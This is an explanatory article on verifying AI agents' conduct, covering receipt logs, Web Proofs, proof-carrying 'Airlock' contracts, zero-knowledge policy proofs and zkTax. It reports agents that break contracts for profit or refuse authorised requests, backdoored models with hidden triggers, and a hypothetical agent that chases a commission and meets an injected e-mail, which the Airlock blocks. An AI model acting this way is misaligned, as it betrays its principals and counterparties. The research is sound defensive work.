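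Such a model may be easier to catch in practice than this suggests. Zhou trained versions of three open models to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger. Ten ordinary prompts exposed the change about 99% of the time, because the training had also altered the models' everyday answers. But Ana can send a model a new message instead of retraining it.

Replaying one agent also reveals little about the agents that supplied its input. If Ana's agent relies on a summary from a research agent that nobody can check, a perfect replay shows only that her agent handled the summary as its model would. Zhou proves more generally that once one link in a chain of agents is unverifiable, nobody can trace the later outputs back to the person who started the chain.

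### Proving what a company's server replied

When the model runs on a company's servers, Ben can't inspect the hardware, and the company is unlikely to produce proofs for him. Grigor and colleagues instead prove a weaker claim, that a particular server sent a particular reply. They use a technique called Web Proofs, which adds an independent notary to the encrypted connection between the agent and the server. The notary and the agent's machine jointly operate the agent's end of the connection, so neither can complete it alone, but only the agent's machine can read the messages. Afterwards the notary signs a commitment to the encrypted exchange. Ana can then show Ben the parts he needs without revealing her password or the rest of the prompt.

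An ordinary call to GPT-4o with a short request took 2.2 seconds, and a notarised one took 3.3. By the 32nd message the notarised call took 7.3 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far and the notary has to process all of it. Routing the call through trusted hardware instead took 2.3 seconds, but this exposes the plain text to the hardware. Grigor and colleagues combined the two methods in a trading agent, using hardware for public price data and Web Proofs for calls to the model. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average, which is slow for high-frequency trading but acceptable for an agent that makes one donation a year.

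A Web Proof depends on an honest notary. If Ana controlled the notary, she could use it to fabricate an exchange. To guard against this, several independent organisations can share the role, or the notary can run in trusted hardware. Using trusted hardware lengthened a session of 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds.

Ana could use the same technique to prove what her bank's website displayed about a payment. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that all such tools can show that data came from a certain source, but not that the source was right. The bank's record is probably enough for a payment, but Ben might want a second source for a weather report or a charity's account of its own work.

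### A receipt for every action

All these methods concern single outputs. To follow what Ana's agent did over a year, Ben needs records, and ordinary logs are poor evidence because whoever runs the agent can edit them. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) proposes a format for signed receipts. It is an individual's proposal, submitted as an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the organisation has not endorsed this one, which expires on 22 October 2026 unless someone renews it.

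Each receipt in the draft records one action. It contains the agent's public key, an identifier for the principal, the time, the tool, and whether the action succeeded, failed or was refused. It can also include hashes of the input and the result, so that Ana can keep the details private and reveal them later if there is a dispute. If the agent works under a set of rules, the receipt also contains a hash of those rules. Each receipt includes the hash of the previous one, and the agent signs the whole receipt.

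Suppose the agent's log for December has three entries: it looked up the charity's account number, paid $6,500, and sent Ben the confirmation. If Ana deletes the payment entry, the hash in the third receipt no longer matches the entry before it. If she changes the amount in the data behind the receipt, that data no longer matches its hash. Ben can find either problem by checking the log from the beginning.

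Dembowski acknowledges that someone with the agent's secret key can rewrite the entire log, recompute every hash and sign it all again. One remedy is to have a separate service sign each receipt too, and another is to publish the latest hash somewhere Ana can't alter it. Ben could also ask for the latest hash on the first of every month and save it, since a rewritten log would no longer match his saved hashes. Attestation also helps, because if the reviewed program created the key inside trusted hardware and never releases it, Ana doesn't have the key.

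### Authentic but incomplete

Even if every receipt is genuine, some may be missing. Suppose the log contains 40 receipts and Ana gives Ben only the first 30. Every signature and hash will still be valid, because each receipt refers only to the one before it. Ana could also run a second copy of the agent. Under the draft, each copy generates its own keys unless the developer has arranged to save them, so the second copy would keep a separate log that Ben might never hear about.

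There is another gap because the agent signs the receipt only after carrying out an action the rules allow. If the machine loses power in between, the payment has no signed receipt. Ana's banking app also doesn't write to the agent's log at all.

Other systems have the same weakness. Grigor and colleagues write that whoever runs the machine can withhold an agent's outputs or present an old proof as new. They suggest trusted timestamps, which would deal with the old proofs but not the withheld outputs. Zhou's basic design assumes that the log's operator never omits a record, but it requires both sides of every exchange to sign, so each can keep a copy. A payment to the charity would therefore be hard to hide unless the charity cooperated.

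How much this matters depends on the clause. For clause (a), Ana needs evidence of one gift. Gaps elsewhere in the log don't help her, except that they could hide a refund, which Ben can ask the charity about. For clause (b), only a complete log would help. Monthly hashes would show Ben that the agent's log hadn't shrunk since he last looked, but not whether Ana had donated by cheque.

### What a purchase record leaves open

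Payments are the most developed use of such records. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

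In Luitel's remedy, the provider first turns the user's instruction into precise limits, gets the user's approval and signs the result. A reference number for the task then accompanies every request and appears in every company's records. The shop checks the order against the signed limits before accepting it. For Ana and Ben, the agreement's hash on the charity's receipt would partly serve the same purpose, since it connects the payment to the promise behind it.

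Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides part of what Luitel wants. Its records can show what limits the user approved and what information each participant in a transaction received. Suppose Ana approves a gift to the relief charity and her agent sends the $6,500 to an organisation with a similar name. The AP2 records could show the mismatch, but Luitel notes that the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss. Ana, the agent's provider and the payment service could all blame one another. Ben also couldn't tell from the records whether an honest mistake by her agent counts as a breach of clause (a), so the agreement has to specify that.

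AP2 also doesn't specify how long each company must keep its evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it later. If Ana makes her gift in January, her proof is due on 1 November of the following year, about 22 months later, so her agent should collect signed copies at the time of payment. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

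### Testing how the agent behaves

Receipts show only what Ana's agent has already done, so before signing, Ben could also look at tests of how it tends to behave. For *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) wrote a contract setting out an agent's duties to its user, gave it to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and tested the model in 47 invented situations. Simple programs checked specific points, such as whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm a transaction, and a language model judged each response as a whole. The agent passed the confirmation check every time. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer cases and all 7 business cases. One problem was that the agent was sometimes too cautious, refusing requests its user had authorised.

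Greenwood warns against generalizing the pass rates beyond these 47 situations. An agent that fails a third of all business cases would still pass seven in a row about 6% of the time. If the 40 consumer cases were a random sample, 33 passes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 91%. But Greenwood selected the cases by hand, so the range for real use may be wider. Only three of the 47 cases tested whether the agent resisted conflicts of interest.

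These tests also measure loyalty to the agent's own user, while Ben wants to know whether Ana's agent will keep a promise to somebody else. The evidence on that is less encouraging, since the agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* broke their contracts when it was convenient. A useful test for Ben would give Ana's agent a signed promise and then make breaking it profitable. Without that temptation, Ben could learn little from even a perfect score about what the agent will do in December. The tester would vary the size of the gain, the chance of detection and whether the principal asks for the breach, and count how often the agent pays anyway.

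Attestation makes such tests more useful because it can tie a result to the agent that signed. If the reviewed code checks the hashes of the weights, the prompt and the tools, Ben can confirm that they are the ones somebody tested. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may update it after the test, and the score would then be for an earlier version. Even with identical software, the result holds only for situations like those in the test. An agent with a perfect score for obeying its user might well cancel the gift if Ana told it to.

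## Checking each action before it is carried out

Ben can use a signed receipt to learn what Ana's agent did, but only afterwards. That may be enough if a gift goes to the wrong organisation, since the recipient can return the money. But nobody can take back a passport scan that an agent has sent to a stranger. It is better to block actions like that until there is a proof that they keep the agreement.

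### The untrusted side finds the proof

The idea comes from research on operating systems. The kernel, the core program that controls a computer, sometimes has to run code from unvetted sources. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and that each piece of code come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the theory in more detail and applied it to hand-written machine code that extends a programming language.

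The developer first compiles the code and proves that it satisfies the policy. The recipient then checks the proof with a simple program, and after that can run the code as often as needed without further checks. Both sides work out the statement to be proved from the code and the policy, so the developer can't prove something easier instead.

Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is quick. The untrusted sender therefore does the hard work, and the recipient has to trust only the checker and the policy. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered code is also safe. A digital signature gives a weaker assurance because, as Necula points out, even a trusted author can make mistakes or act maliciously.

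This works for a program whose instructions are all available for analysis. But an AI agent chooses its next step after reading the result of the last one, and nobody can currently prove what a large language model will choose.

### The travel contract

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring a proof for each action instead of one for the whole program. The agent runs inside an "Airlock", an isolated environment from which it can affect the outside world only by calling tools from a fixed list. With each tool call, such as "book this hotel for 900 EUR", the agent must submit a proof that the call respects the contract. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the call. Otherwise, it returns an error message, and the agent can correct the proof or change its plan. Anyone can host the Airlock, since both parties can use remote attestation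 to check which software it runs.

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent. The contract has these parts:

- Clauses, which must hold at every moment. Spending commitments, including fees, stay within 2,000 EUR. The passport goes only to the designated consulate. Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
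- A goal, which is confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa.
- Items in custody. The Airlock holds the passport and an escrow of 300 EUR, the agency's fee, which is separate from the travel budget.
- Tools for rating a hotel, booking it, downloading e-mail, sending the passport and collecting the fee.
- An ending if the goal isn't met. The family gets the 300 EUR back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

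The ratings come from a language model and a prompt that both sides fixed at signing. In symbols, with x standing for the records of the task, the clauses are

B(x) ⟺ x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ x.rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h,

and the goal is

Goal(x) ⟺ x.booked includes a hotel for each of nights 1, 2 and 3 ∧ x.visa = granted.

Ciliberto and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to get around these terms:

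| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 EUR | Rejected | No qualifying rating on record |
| Rate the Belvedere | Runs and returns 5 | Anyone may ask for a rating |
| Rate the Belvedere again | Runs and returns 5 | The first rating is on record |
| Rate the Hotel Aurora | Runs and returns 8 | Anyone may ask for a rating |
| Book the Aurora for night 1 at 900 EUR | Runs | 8 ≥ 7 and 900 ≤ 2,000 |
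| Send the passport to an address found in an e-mail | Rejected | The recipient isn't the consulate |
| Collect the fee | Rejected | The visa is still pending |
| Collect the fee after the bookings and the visa | Runs and pays the agency 300 EUR | The goal holds |

The agent chose the Belvedere because that hotel pays the agency a commission. The e-mail was a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants to redirect an agent that reads it. Both requests fail because each would require the agent to prove a false statement. The Airlock does not detect the commission or the injection.

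After the first booking, 1,100 EUR remain for two nights, which the agent can divide as it likes. If it spends another 900 EUR on the second night, a 260 EUR room on the third will fail the check even in a hotel rated 8, because the total would be 2,060 EUR and the budget is 2,000 EUR. Many existing safeguards for agents use rules about which calls to allow. A rule such as "at most 700 EUR a night" would have blocked the Aurora even if cheap rooms were available for the other two nights.

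The last row protects both sides. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it can't withhold a fee the agency has earned, and the agency can't collect the fee before it has arranged the trip.

### What each call has to prove

The Airlock builds the statement to be proved from the clauses, the part of the records that the agent can see, and a model of each tool. Each model, written D(i, s, s′), lists the states s′ that a call with input i might pass through or end in if it starts in state s. A state is a full set of the records that matter to the contract, including some that the agent can't see, such as the passport's contents.

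Suppose the agent sees the view v and requests a call with input i. It has to prove that, for every state s that would look like v and satisfies the clauses C:

1. D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′;
2. C(s′) holds for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds.

The second condition covers every outcome in the model, including states partway through a call. When the agent books the Aurora, the hotel might accept, refuse or not answer. The 900 EUR cap includes fees, so commitments are at most 900 EUR in all three cases. If the tool had no cap on fees, the agent could not prove that it would stay within the budget, and the booking would fail the check.

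The first condition is needed because, if the model listed no outcomes for a call, the second condition would be true automatically, with no outcomes to check. The first condition also controls payment. The model of the tool that pays the fee lists no outcomes unless the goal holds, so the agent has to prove that it does before the Airlock will pay.

The world changes while the agent works on a proof. Meanwhile, the Airlock keeps running short control steps, in which it reads the state again and then waits, fixes a problem or ends the contract. The agent therefore states a number of steps, n, in its request, and its proof has to cover every state that could arise within n steps. If more than n steps have passed, or another of the agent's calls has run in between, the agent has to start again from newer information. A larger n gives the agent more time but makes the proof harder, because more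 could have changed.

Control steps also enforce the deadline. Suppose the Airlock checks the clock every hour and a refund takes up to ten minutes. If fewer than 70 minutes remain at a check, it has to start the refund immediately, because a refund started at the next check might not finish in time.

Ciliberto and colleagues show that no safe rule that uses the same models and the same view could allow more calls than this condition. The Airlock can still block a harmless call if the model includes an outcome that would never happen in practice, or if the agent fails to find a proof that exists. No general procedure can settle every statement of this kind, but simple statements like those in the travel contract mostly need routine arithmetic, which existing software can handle.

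### Commitment and completion

The first guarantee is commitment. If s(t) is the state at time t, then

C(s(t)) holds at every t from the start of the contract until it closes.

The proof is by induction on the sequence of operations. The Airlock activates the contract only in a state that satisfies its clauses. Every later operation is either a call with an accepted proof or a control step already proved safe. If the clauses are satisfied when either kind of operation begins, they stay satisfied throughout it, so they are also satisfied when the next one begins. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so it also covers hijacked or malicious agents.

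This is still a statement about records. To extend it to the world, Ciliberto and colleagues require the records to remain an accurate description of the world, and the clauses to be strong enough that keeping them gives the parties the protection they want. If w(t) is the world at time t and Safe is that protection, the guarantee becomes

Safe(w(t)) holds at every t from the start of the contract until it closes.

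For payments, accuracy depends on the order of events, so the Airlock's payment routine records an instruction before sending it to the payment company. If the connection drops before an answer arrives, the 900 EUR stays on record because the company may still charge it. As long as the company respects the cap in each instruction, the actual charge is at most that cap. The cap is at most the recorded amount, and the recorded amounts add up to at most 2,000 EUR.

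The second guarantee is completion. The contract ends in at most one of three ways:

- void, if the conditions for starting it did not hold, for example because the escrow never arrived;
- settled, if the agreed payment ran, in which case the goal held in the world when the payment started;
- terminated, if a control step found a reason to end it, such as the deadline.

If the contract starts and has a deadline, either settlement or termination begins by that deadline. Completion does not mean that the agency will get the visa, or that a bank will finish a transfer the Airlock has ordered.

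### Who answers for the assumptions

The theorems depend on seven assumptions. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record, before signing, who answers for each one that remains unproved. Their own allocation is an illustration, and it comes out roughly like this for the travel contract:

| Assumption | What has to be true | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only true statements | A small, open proof checker |
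| Coverage | The models include everything that can happen during an operation | The tools' developers and the outside services |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts with its clauses satisfied, and control steps keep them so | A proof that the Airlock checks before the start |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified and carries out exactly the call that the agent proved | The Airlock's open code, with attestation |
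| Fidelity | The records keep describing the world correctly | The payment company, the hotels and whoever writes the recording software |
| Adequacy | Keeping the clauses is enough to protect the parties | The family and the agency |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The Airlock's provider |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, so the parties can reuse the same analysis when they change agents. They can handle an assumption in four ways: prove it from more basic ones, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or accept the risk. For instance, a payment company might promise to respect its caps while someone compares its statements with the Airlock's records. The promise makes the company responsible to the family for an overcharge, but it isn't evidence that the caps work.

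Ciliberto and colleagues also wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. They chose Lean for the proofs that accompany tool calls too. Checking the proofs this way gives good reason to believe that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but it is not evidence that a particular hotel honours its confirmations.

The paper reports no measurements of agents at work. The session with the travel agency's agent is an illustration, and its proof scripts are schematic. According to the paper, a useful test would measure whether contracts capture what people meant, whether agents find proofs before their allowance runs out, and whether they finish useful work at an acceptable total cost. The test would also have to count rejected calls, since an Airlock could prevent every violation by rejecting everything. Until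 someone runs such a test, it is hard to know whether the method is practical for much beyond simple budgets and lists of permitted recipients.

### Certificates that can hide the data

The Airlock also keeps a log of its readings and of every accepted request, and both parties can read it. That would be a problem for Ana, who doesn't want Ben to learn her income. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a different kind of proof to an agent's action. This proof is short and can hide the data behind it.

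The method first turns a condition into arithmetic. A true statement gets the value 0, and a false one gets a positive number:

| Condition | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| x equals y | (x − y)² |
| both P and Q | value of P + value of Q |
| either P or Q | value of P × value of Q |
| P for every entry in a table | sum of the values of P over the entries |
| x is less than y | 0 if true, 1 if false |

Suppose the relief charity has the code number 17 and Ana's agent has to send it exactly $6,500. The condition on a payment of a dollars to recipient r becomes (r − 17)² + (a − 6,500)². A correct payment gives 0. If the agent sends $6,400 to the right charity, the result is 10,000, so the payment fails. Without the squares, a shortfall of 100 in one term could cancel out an excess of 100 in the other. If a second charity with the number 42 were also acceptable, the first term would become (r − 17)²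 × (r − 42)², which is 0 for either charity.

Calculations with many steps need a table that includes the intermediate steps. In Gabbay's example, a table that proves 2² = 4 has columns for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, and each of the last two columns points to the one it builds on. A table with only the final answer fails the condition, even though the answer is right, because it contains no evidence for that answer.

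A cryptographic proof system would then produce a certificate for the statement

there is a w such that R(pub, w) = 0,

where R is the arithmetic version of the condition, pub is the public data about the action, and w is data that can stay private, such as Ana's income. The receiving system checks the certificate and rejects the action if the check fails. It doesn't have to inspect the agent or repeat its calculation. The certificate also identifies the policy and the key for checking it, so an agent can't pass one test and present the result as another.

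Gabbay describes this as a cryptographic relative of proof-carrying code. In his proofs, "for every" means every entry in a finite table that the prover supplies, while the Airlock's proofs cover every state that the models allow, including outcomes that never happen. A certificate is therefore better suited to a fact about existing data, such as whether 20 times Ana's gifts is at least her income, and the Airlock to an action with an uncertain result, such as a booking with unknown fees.

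The certificates are also at an earlier stage. Gabbay gives the mathematics and a plan, and says he is still working on an implementation and on a constraint system suited to existing proof software. He reports no proving times. Even a finished system would not show that the policy was good, or that the software translating it into arithmetic had no bugs.

### Proving that a hidden policy allowed an action

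Sometimes the rules are what someone wants to hide. A bank applies fraud rules to every purchase on a company card, and if it published them, fraudsters would know how to avoid them. Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026), in *ERC-8354*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain from July 2026, propose a way to prove that secret rules allowed an agent's action. The operator of the rules registers a hash of them in advance. When an agent wants to act, the process continues as follows:

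1. The operator's software applies the rules to the proposed action and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rules with the registered hash gave the answer "allow".
2. The proof is valid only for that agent, that action and one address that may carry it out. It has an expiry time and a number that makes it usable only once.
3. A smart contract called a guard hashes the action it is about to perform and compares the result with the hash in the proof.
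4. The guard runs nine checks in a fixed order. They include whether the proof is valid, unexpired and unused, and whether the rules are recent enough.
5. If every check succeeds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the whole transaction fails.

The program that applies the rules treats them as hidden input. An operator can therefore change the rules every week without giving the guard a new key for checking proofs. Because the program must handle different sets of rules, its proofs take more computation than those of a program built for one set.

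The proofs give the guard only limited assurance. As Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge, an operator could register the rule "always allow", and the proofs would still be valid. They would also be valid if the program consistently misread a sensible rule. The operator can replace the program, which changes what every later proof means, so the draft advises treating an unannounced replacement as if the operator had withdrawn the rules. A permission may keep working for a grace period after the operator removes it, because copies of the registry on other blockchains take time to update. If the operator's software is offline, the agent can't act.

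Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge, since an agent that gets a refusal can't see why. The operator can show the rules to an auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with the registered hash. If the rules are simple enough to guess, the operator has to add a random string before hashing them, as with Ana's income. The draft's test suite runs the guard with a stand-in for the proof checker, so the tests show that the guard handles its checks in the right order, but not that the cryptography works or how long it takes.

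Hiding the policy from Ben would not help him find out whether Ana's agent will keep clause (a), because the clause is the policy. He and Ana could still use the draft to hide their terms from the public. Ana would show Ben the rules privately, he would check their hash, and the blockchain would record that each payment had passed the check without revealing the rules. The payments would still be public, because the draft hides only the policy.

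### What gets past the gate

A valid proof doesn't prevent a breach if the model of the tool is wrong. Suppose that in the model of the booking tool, the charge never exceeds the stated amount, but the payment company adds 5% for foreign cards. The agent makes three bookings that come to 1,980 EUR, and the Airlock accepts all three proofs. The company charges the family 2,079 EUR, but the Airlock's records show 1,980. The parties could add a remedy, such as a refund from reserved funds whenever the company's statement shows a higher total than the Airlock's records. But the refund would come after the breach, and the refund tool would also need a correct model.

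The meaning of a record also matters. If "confirmed booking" means that a hotel once issued a confirmation, the record remains true after the hotel cancels, and the agency could collect its 300 EUR for a trip with no room on the second night. If the record means that the hotel is still holding the room, the contract depends on the hotel's reliability.

Clauses can be wrong even when every model is right. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Their own travel contract may have a similar gap. Its goal requires a hotel for each night, but the formula doesn't require the hotels to be in the same city, so three hotels in three countries would satisfy it unless the booking tool is limited to one destination. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary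 language and search for absurd results they allow. This might catch many mistakes before signing, though nobody has tested how many. The rating model is another weak point, since a hotel could write its description to win a high score.

An Airlock could also enforce a harmful agreement. Two companies that want to fix prices would benefit from a commitment that neither company's agent can break. Ciliberto and colleagues mention extra approval or disclosure for some kinds of contract, but leave open who should decide.

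For Ana and Ben, the gate would work well for the payment itself. Ana could place $6,500 in the Airlock's custody under a clause that the money can go only to the relief charity. Her agent then couldn't send it to an organisation with a similar name, even by mistake. It is less clear that this is worth the trouble, because Ben could ask the charity for a receipt instead, and writing the contract and its models would add to the cost of checking, V. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract, while Ana and Ben would need to bind two agents. It leaves the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper.

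Clause (b) shows a limit of the method. Suppose the contract includes all of Ana's campaign gifts in its records and requires the total to stay at zero. Ana can donate from her phone at any time, so an accurate model of the Airlock waiting would have to include a state in which the total is $500. The control step would then fail its own safety condition, and the Airlock could not start the contract. If the drafters left her phone out of the model, the contract would start and every proof would pass, but the guarantee would depend on a false assumption.

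The isolation assumption doesn't help, because it covers the agent and the programs that run for it, not Ana. The agents could fall back on the narrower clause about named accounts and give the Airlock sole control of those accounts. The Airlock could then block any payment from them to a listed committee, whereas a bank statement would show Ben the payment only after it had been made. It still couldn't block payments Ana made in cash or from her other accounts.

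## Proving a fact from a tax return without showing the return

An Airlock could make sure that Ana's $6,500 reaches the relief charity, but Ben also needs to know whether $6,500 is 5% of her income. Her tax return is the natural place to look because it contains her income and, if she lists her deductions individually instead of taking the fixed standard deduction, her gifts to charity. She signs it under penalties of perjury, so a false figure could cost her much more than her $4,000 deposit. She also files it with a tax authority that receives separate reports from her employer and her bank.

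Ana could file her return as usual and later show Ben a proof about it. The tax authority, or a preparer both sides trust, would have to sign the figures, but the signer wouldn't need to know about the agreement. Ana could instead attach a proof to the return for the authority to check, such as one showing that her deduction matches receipts the charity has signed, but Ben would learn nothing unless the authority told him the result. The proof for Ben is more useful to Ana and Ben, and researchers have built a prototype of it.

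### How zkTax works

American presidents have traditionally released their tax returns, but some public officials have refused. *zkTax* (Berke, South and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for an official to publish one line of a return, such as the total tax paid, with a proof that the line is genuine. The method needs a service that signs returns, a program that makes proofs and a program that checks them. The signing service could be the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, or a company that prepares returns, such as TurboTax.

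For Ana, it would work like this:

1. The tax service writes her return into a text file x, including the form's name and the year. It computes the hash y = H(x), signs it with its secret key sk to get S = sign(sk, y), and sends her x and S.
2. Ana opens both in a program on her own computer and marks the parts she wants to hide.
3. The program puts x and S into a circuit, which is a fixed set of equations that a proof system can handle. The circuit recomputes H(x) and requires verify(H(x), pk, S) = true, where pk is the tax service's public key. If the signature doesn't match, Ana gets no proof.
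4. The circuit replaces every hidden character with a space. The program then outputs the redacted file x′ and a proof π.
5. Ana sends x′ and π to Ben, whose program checks them using pk and a key made from the same public circuit.

In symbols, π proves that

there are x, S and r such that verify(H(x), pk, S) = true and redact(x, r) = x′,

where r marks the hidden characters. Ben couldn't check S himself, because he would need the whole return to compute H(x). The check therefore happens inside the circuit on Ana's computer, and π shows him that it succeeded.

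The tax service signs the return once, however many proofs Ana makes from it. In an older approach, the service signs every line separately, and Ana shows Ben only the lines he needs. Berke and colleagues point out that the signature or the key then grows with the length of the document. Unlike a circuit, separate signatures also can't show that one hidden number is larger than another.

Redaction may reveal more than Ana intends. Each hidden character becomes one space, so seven spaces after the label for income would suggest a six-digit number with a comma. She should hide the labels too. In Berke and colleagues' design, whoever receives the proof also receives S. Someone who already knew most of Ana's return, such as a former husband, could use S to check guesses about the rest. It would be safer to keep S private and have the tax service add a random string to x.

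### The prototype

The prototype uses the hash function MiMC-7 and the signature method EdDSA. The computation needed to make a proof depends largely on how many multiplications the circuit contains, and MiMC needs relatively few. The tax service has to use both methods too, because the circuit can't check any others.

The proof system, Groth16, makes very short proofs but requires a setup in which someone generates its keys from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Berke and colleagues use values from Perpetual Powers of Tau, a public ceremony in which many people contribute randomness in turn. The result is safe if at least one of them deleted their contribution. Groth16 also needs a second round of setup for each new circuit. If Ana and Ben write their own test, Ben's agent should take part in that round, since Ana could otherwise keep the secret numbers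 and forge proofs.

The prototype's tax service is a mock-up. A user uploads a completed form and the website signs it with its own key, so a proof shows only that the website signed those figures. The prototype accepts the 2020 version of Form 1040, the main US return for individuals, and its input is limited to 1,500 characters. Larger circuits can accept longer inputs but need larger files. As a demonstration, Berke and colleagues took a public official's published return and hid everything except the name and the taxable income. They did not study how people would use the system with real tax data, and they don't know whether landlords or lenders would accept the proofs.

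### Clause (a) as a proof

Redaction is not enough for clause (a), because Ben would have to see Ana's income to check the 5%. Berke and colleagues suggest, as an extension, a circuit that tests whether donations exceed a certain percentage of income. They didn't build it, but it would need only a few more equations. Its inputs could be:

| Input | Value | Does Ben see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted gross income, a | $120,000 | No |
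| Gifts, g | $6,500 | No |
| The rest of the signed file x, and the signature S | | No |
| The tax service's public key, pk | | Yes |
| Tax year | the year in the agreement | Yes |
| Name and public key of the taxpayer | Ana's | Yes |
| Minimum gift, m | $1,000 | Yes |
| Hash of the agreement | 64 characters | Yes |

The circuit would then require that:

1. verify(H(x), pk, S) = true;
2. the year, name and public key in x are the ones Ben sees;
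3. 20 × g ≥ a;
4. g ≥ m.

The minimum gift deals with the case in which Ana's income is negative and she gives nothing.

The third condition takes some care, because Groth16 works with remainders after division by a very large prime number P. In this arithmetic −2,000 is the same as P − 2,000, so an equation can't simply ask whether a number is negative. Instead, the circuit computes d = 20 × g − a and requires Ana's program to write d as a binary number of 40 digits:

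d = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2³⁹b₃₉, where bᵢ × (bᵢ − 1) = 0 for every i.

The last equation forces each digit to be 0 or 1. Ana's d is 130,000 − 120,000 = 10,000, which fits easily in 40 binary digits. If she had given $5,900, d would be −2,000, which the equations treat as P − 2,000. That number has about 254 binary digits, so no choice of 40 digits would satisfy the equations, and she couldn't make a proof.

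A valid proof shows Ben that the tax service signed a file for Ana for that year, and that the gifts in it were at least 5% of her income and at least $1,000. It doesn't show him her income, the amount of her gifts or how far they exceeded 5%. But if she also sent him the charity's receipt for $6,500, he could work out that her income was at most $130,000, so she should keep the receipt private too.

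On an American return, income is on Form 1040 and itemised gifts are on a separate page called Schedule A. The tax service has to sign them together. Suppose it signed them separately, and Ana earned $60,000 two years ago. This year she earned $120,000 and gave $3,200. She could combine the old Form 1040 with the new Schedule A, and the test would pass because 20 × 3,200 is 64,000, which is more than 60,000. Separate signatures would be enough only if both files contained the same year and return number and the circuit compared them.

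The two forms together might not fit into 1,500 characters, which would require a larger circuit. To avoid this, the tax service could sign an extract of a few hundred characters containing the year, the name, the public key, the two amounts and the random string.

Schedule A gives the total of cash gifts but doesn't name the charities, and clause (a) requires a gift to a particular charity. The circuit could instead take g from a receipt signed by the relief charity and take only a from the return. It would check both signatures without revealing either document. A draft international standard on privacy and zero-knowledge proofs, ISO/IEC 27565, has separate sections on proving the contents of one authoritative document and of several.

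### Tying the proof to one agreement

The year in condition 2 stops Ana from using an old return from a year when she gave more. The name and public key stop her from using somebody else's return. She might find someone with the same name who gave more, so the name isn't enough without the key. The key isn't enough by itself either, because a friend could ask the tax service to put her key into his file. For this to work, the tax service has to check who is asking before it adds a key, and Ana has to sign the agreement with the same key.

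The agreement's hash prevents Ana from using the same proof for Ben and for four other people with similar agreements. A proof made for Ben fails when another counterparty checks it against the hash of a different agreement.

But Ana still has the signed return, and she could make a separate proof from it for each of the five agreements. To detect this, the tax service could put a secret number k into her file, and the circuit could publish

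tag = Hash(k ‖ year).

Every proof from the same return would have the same tag, whichever agreement it was for. Ben could look up the tag in a public register and reject the proof if it already appeared beside another agreement. Liu and Green's settlement contract uses a similar value to prevent anyone from collecting money twice. Ana must not be able to choose k, or she could pick a new one for each agreement. The register also works only if her other counterparties use it. Printing the agreement's hash on the charity's receipt is still simpler.

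### Proofs for the tax authority to check

A proof sent to the tax authority can help show that what Ana declared was correct. *Filling the Tax Gap via Programmable Money* (Karakostas and Kiayias, 2021) presents two ways to do this for digital money on a shared ledger, such as a currency a central bank might issue. "Programmable" means that rules in the software determine when the money can move.

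In the simpler design, all coins freeze at the end of the tax year unless they are at an address the tax authority has signed. Owners can unfreeze their coins only by sending them to such an address. The authority records who owns each signed address, so it can add up each person's holdings. Anyone who hides coins from the authority can't spend them. In a version based on Bitcoin, the freeze would happen every 52,560 blocks, or about once a year.

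The other design leaves the ledger as it is and relies on proofs. Everyone can see the balance at each address, but not who owns it. Suppose a public list has three addresses with balances of 300, 700 and 200 coins, and Ana owns the first and the third. For each address i, she publishes

pᵢ = g^(sᵢ × balanceᵢ) × h^(vᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 if she declares the address as hers and 0 if she doesn't, vᵢ is a random number, and g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. This is called a Pedersen commitment. The random number hides which addresses she has declared, and she can't later claim that pᵢ contained something else.

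When anyone multiplies the three values together, the exponents add up, giving

Z = g^500 × h^v, with v = v₁ + v₂ + v₃.

Ana tells the authority privately that her total Θ is 500 and then proves it with a short exchange called a Schnorr protocol:

1. Ana picks a random number r and sends λ = h^r.
2. The authority replies with a random number c.
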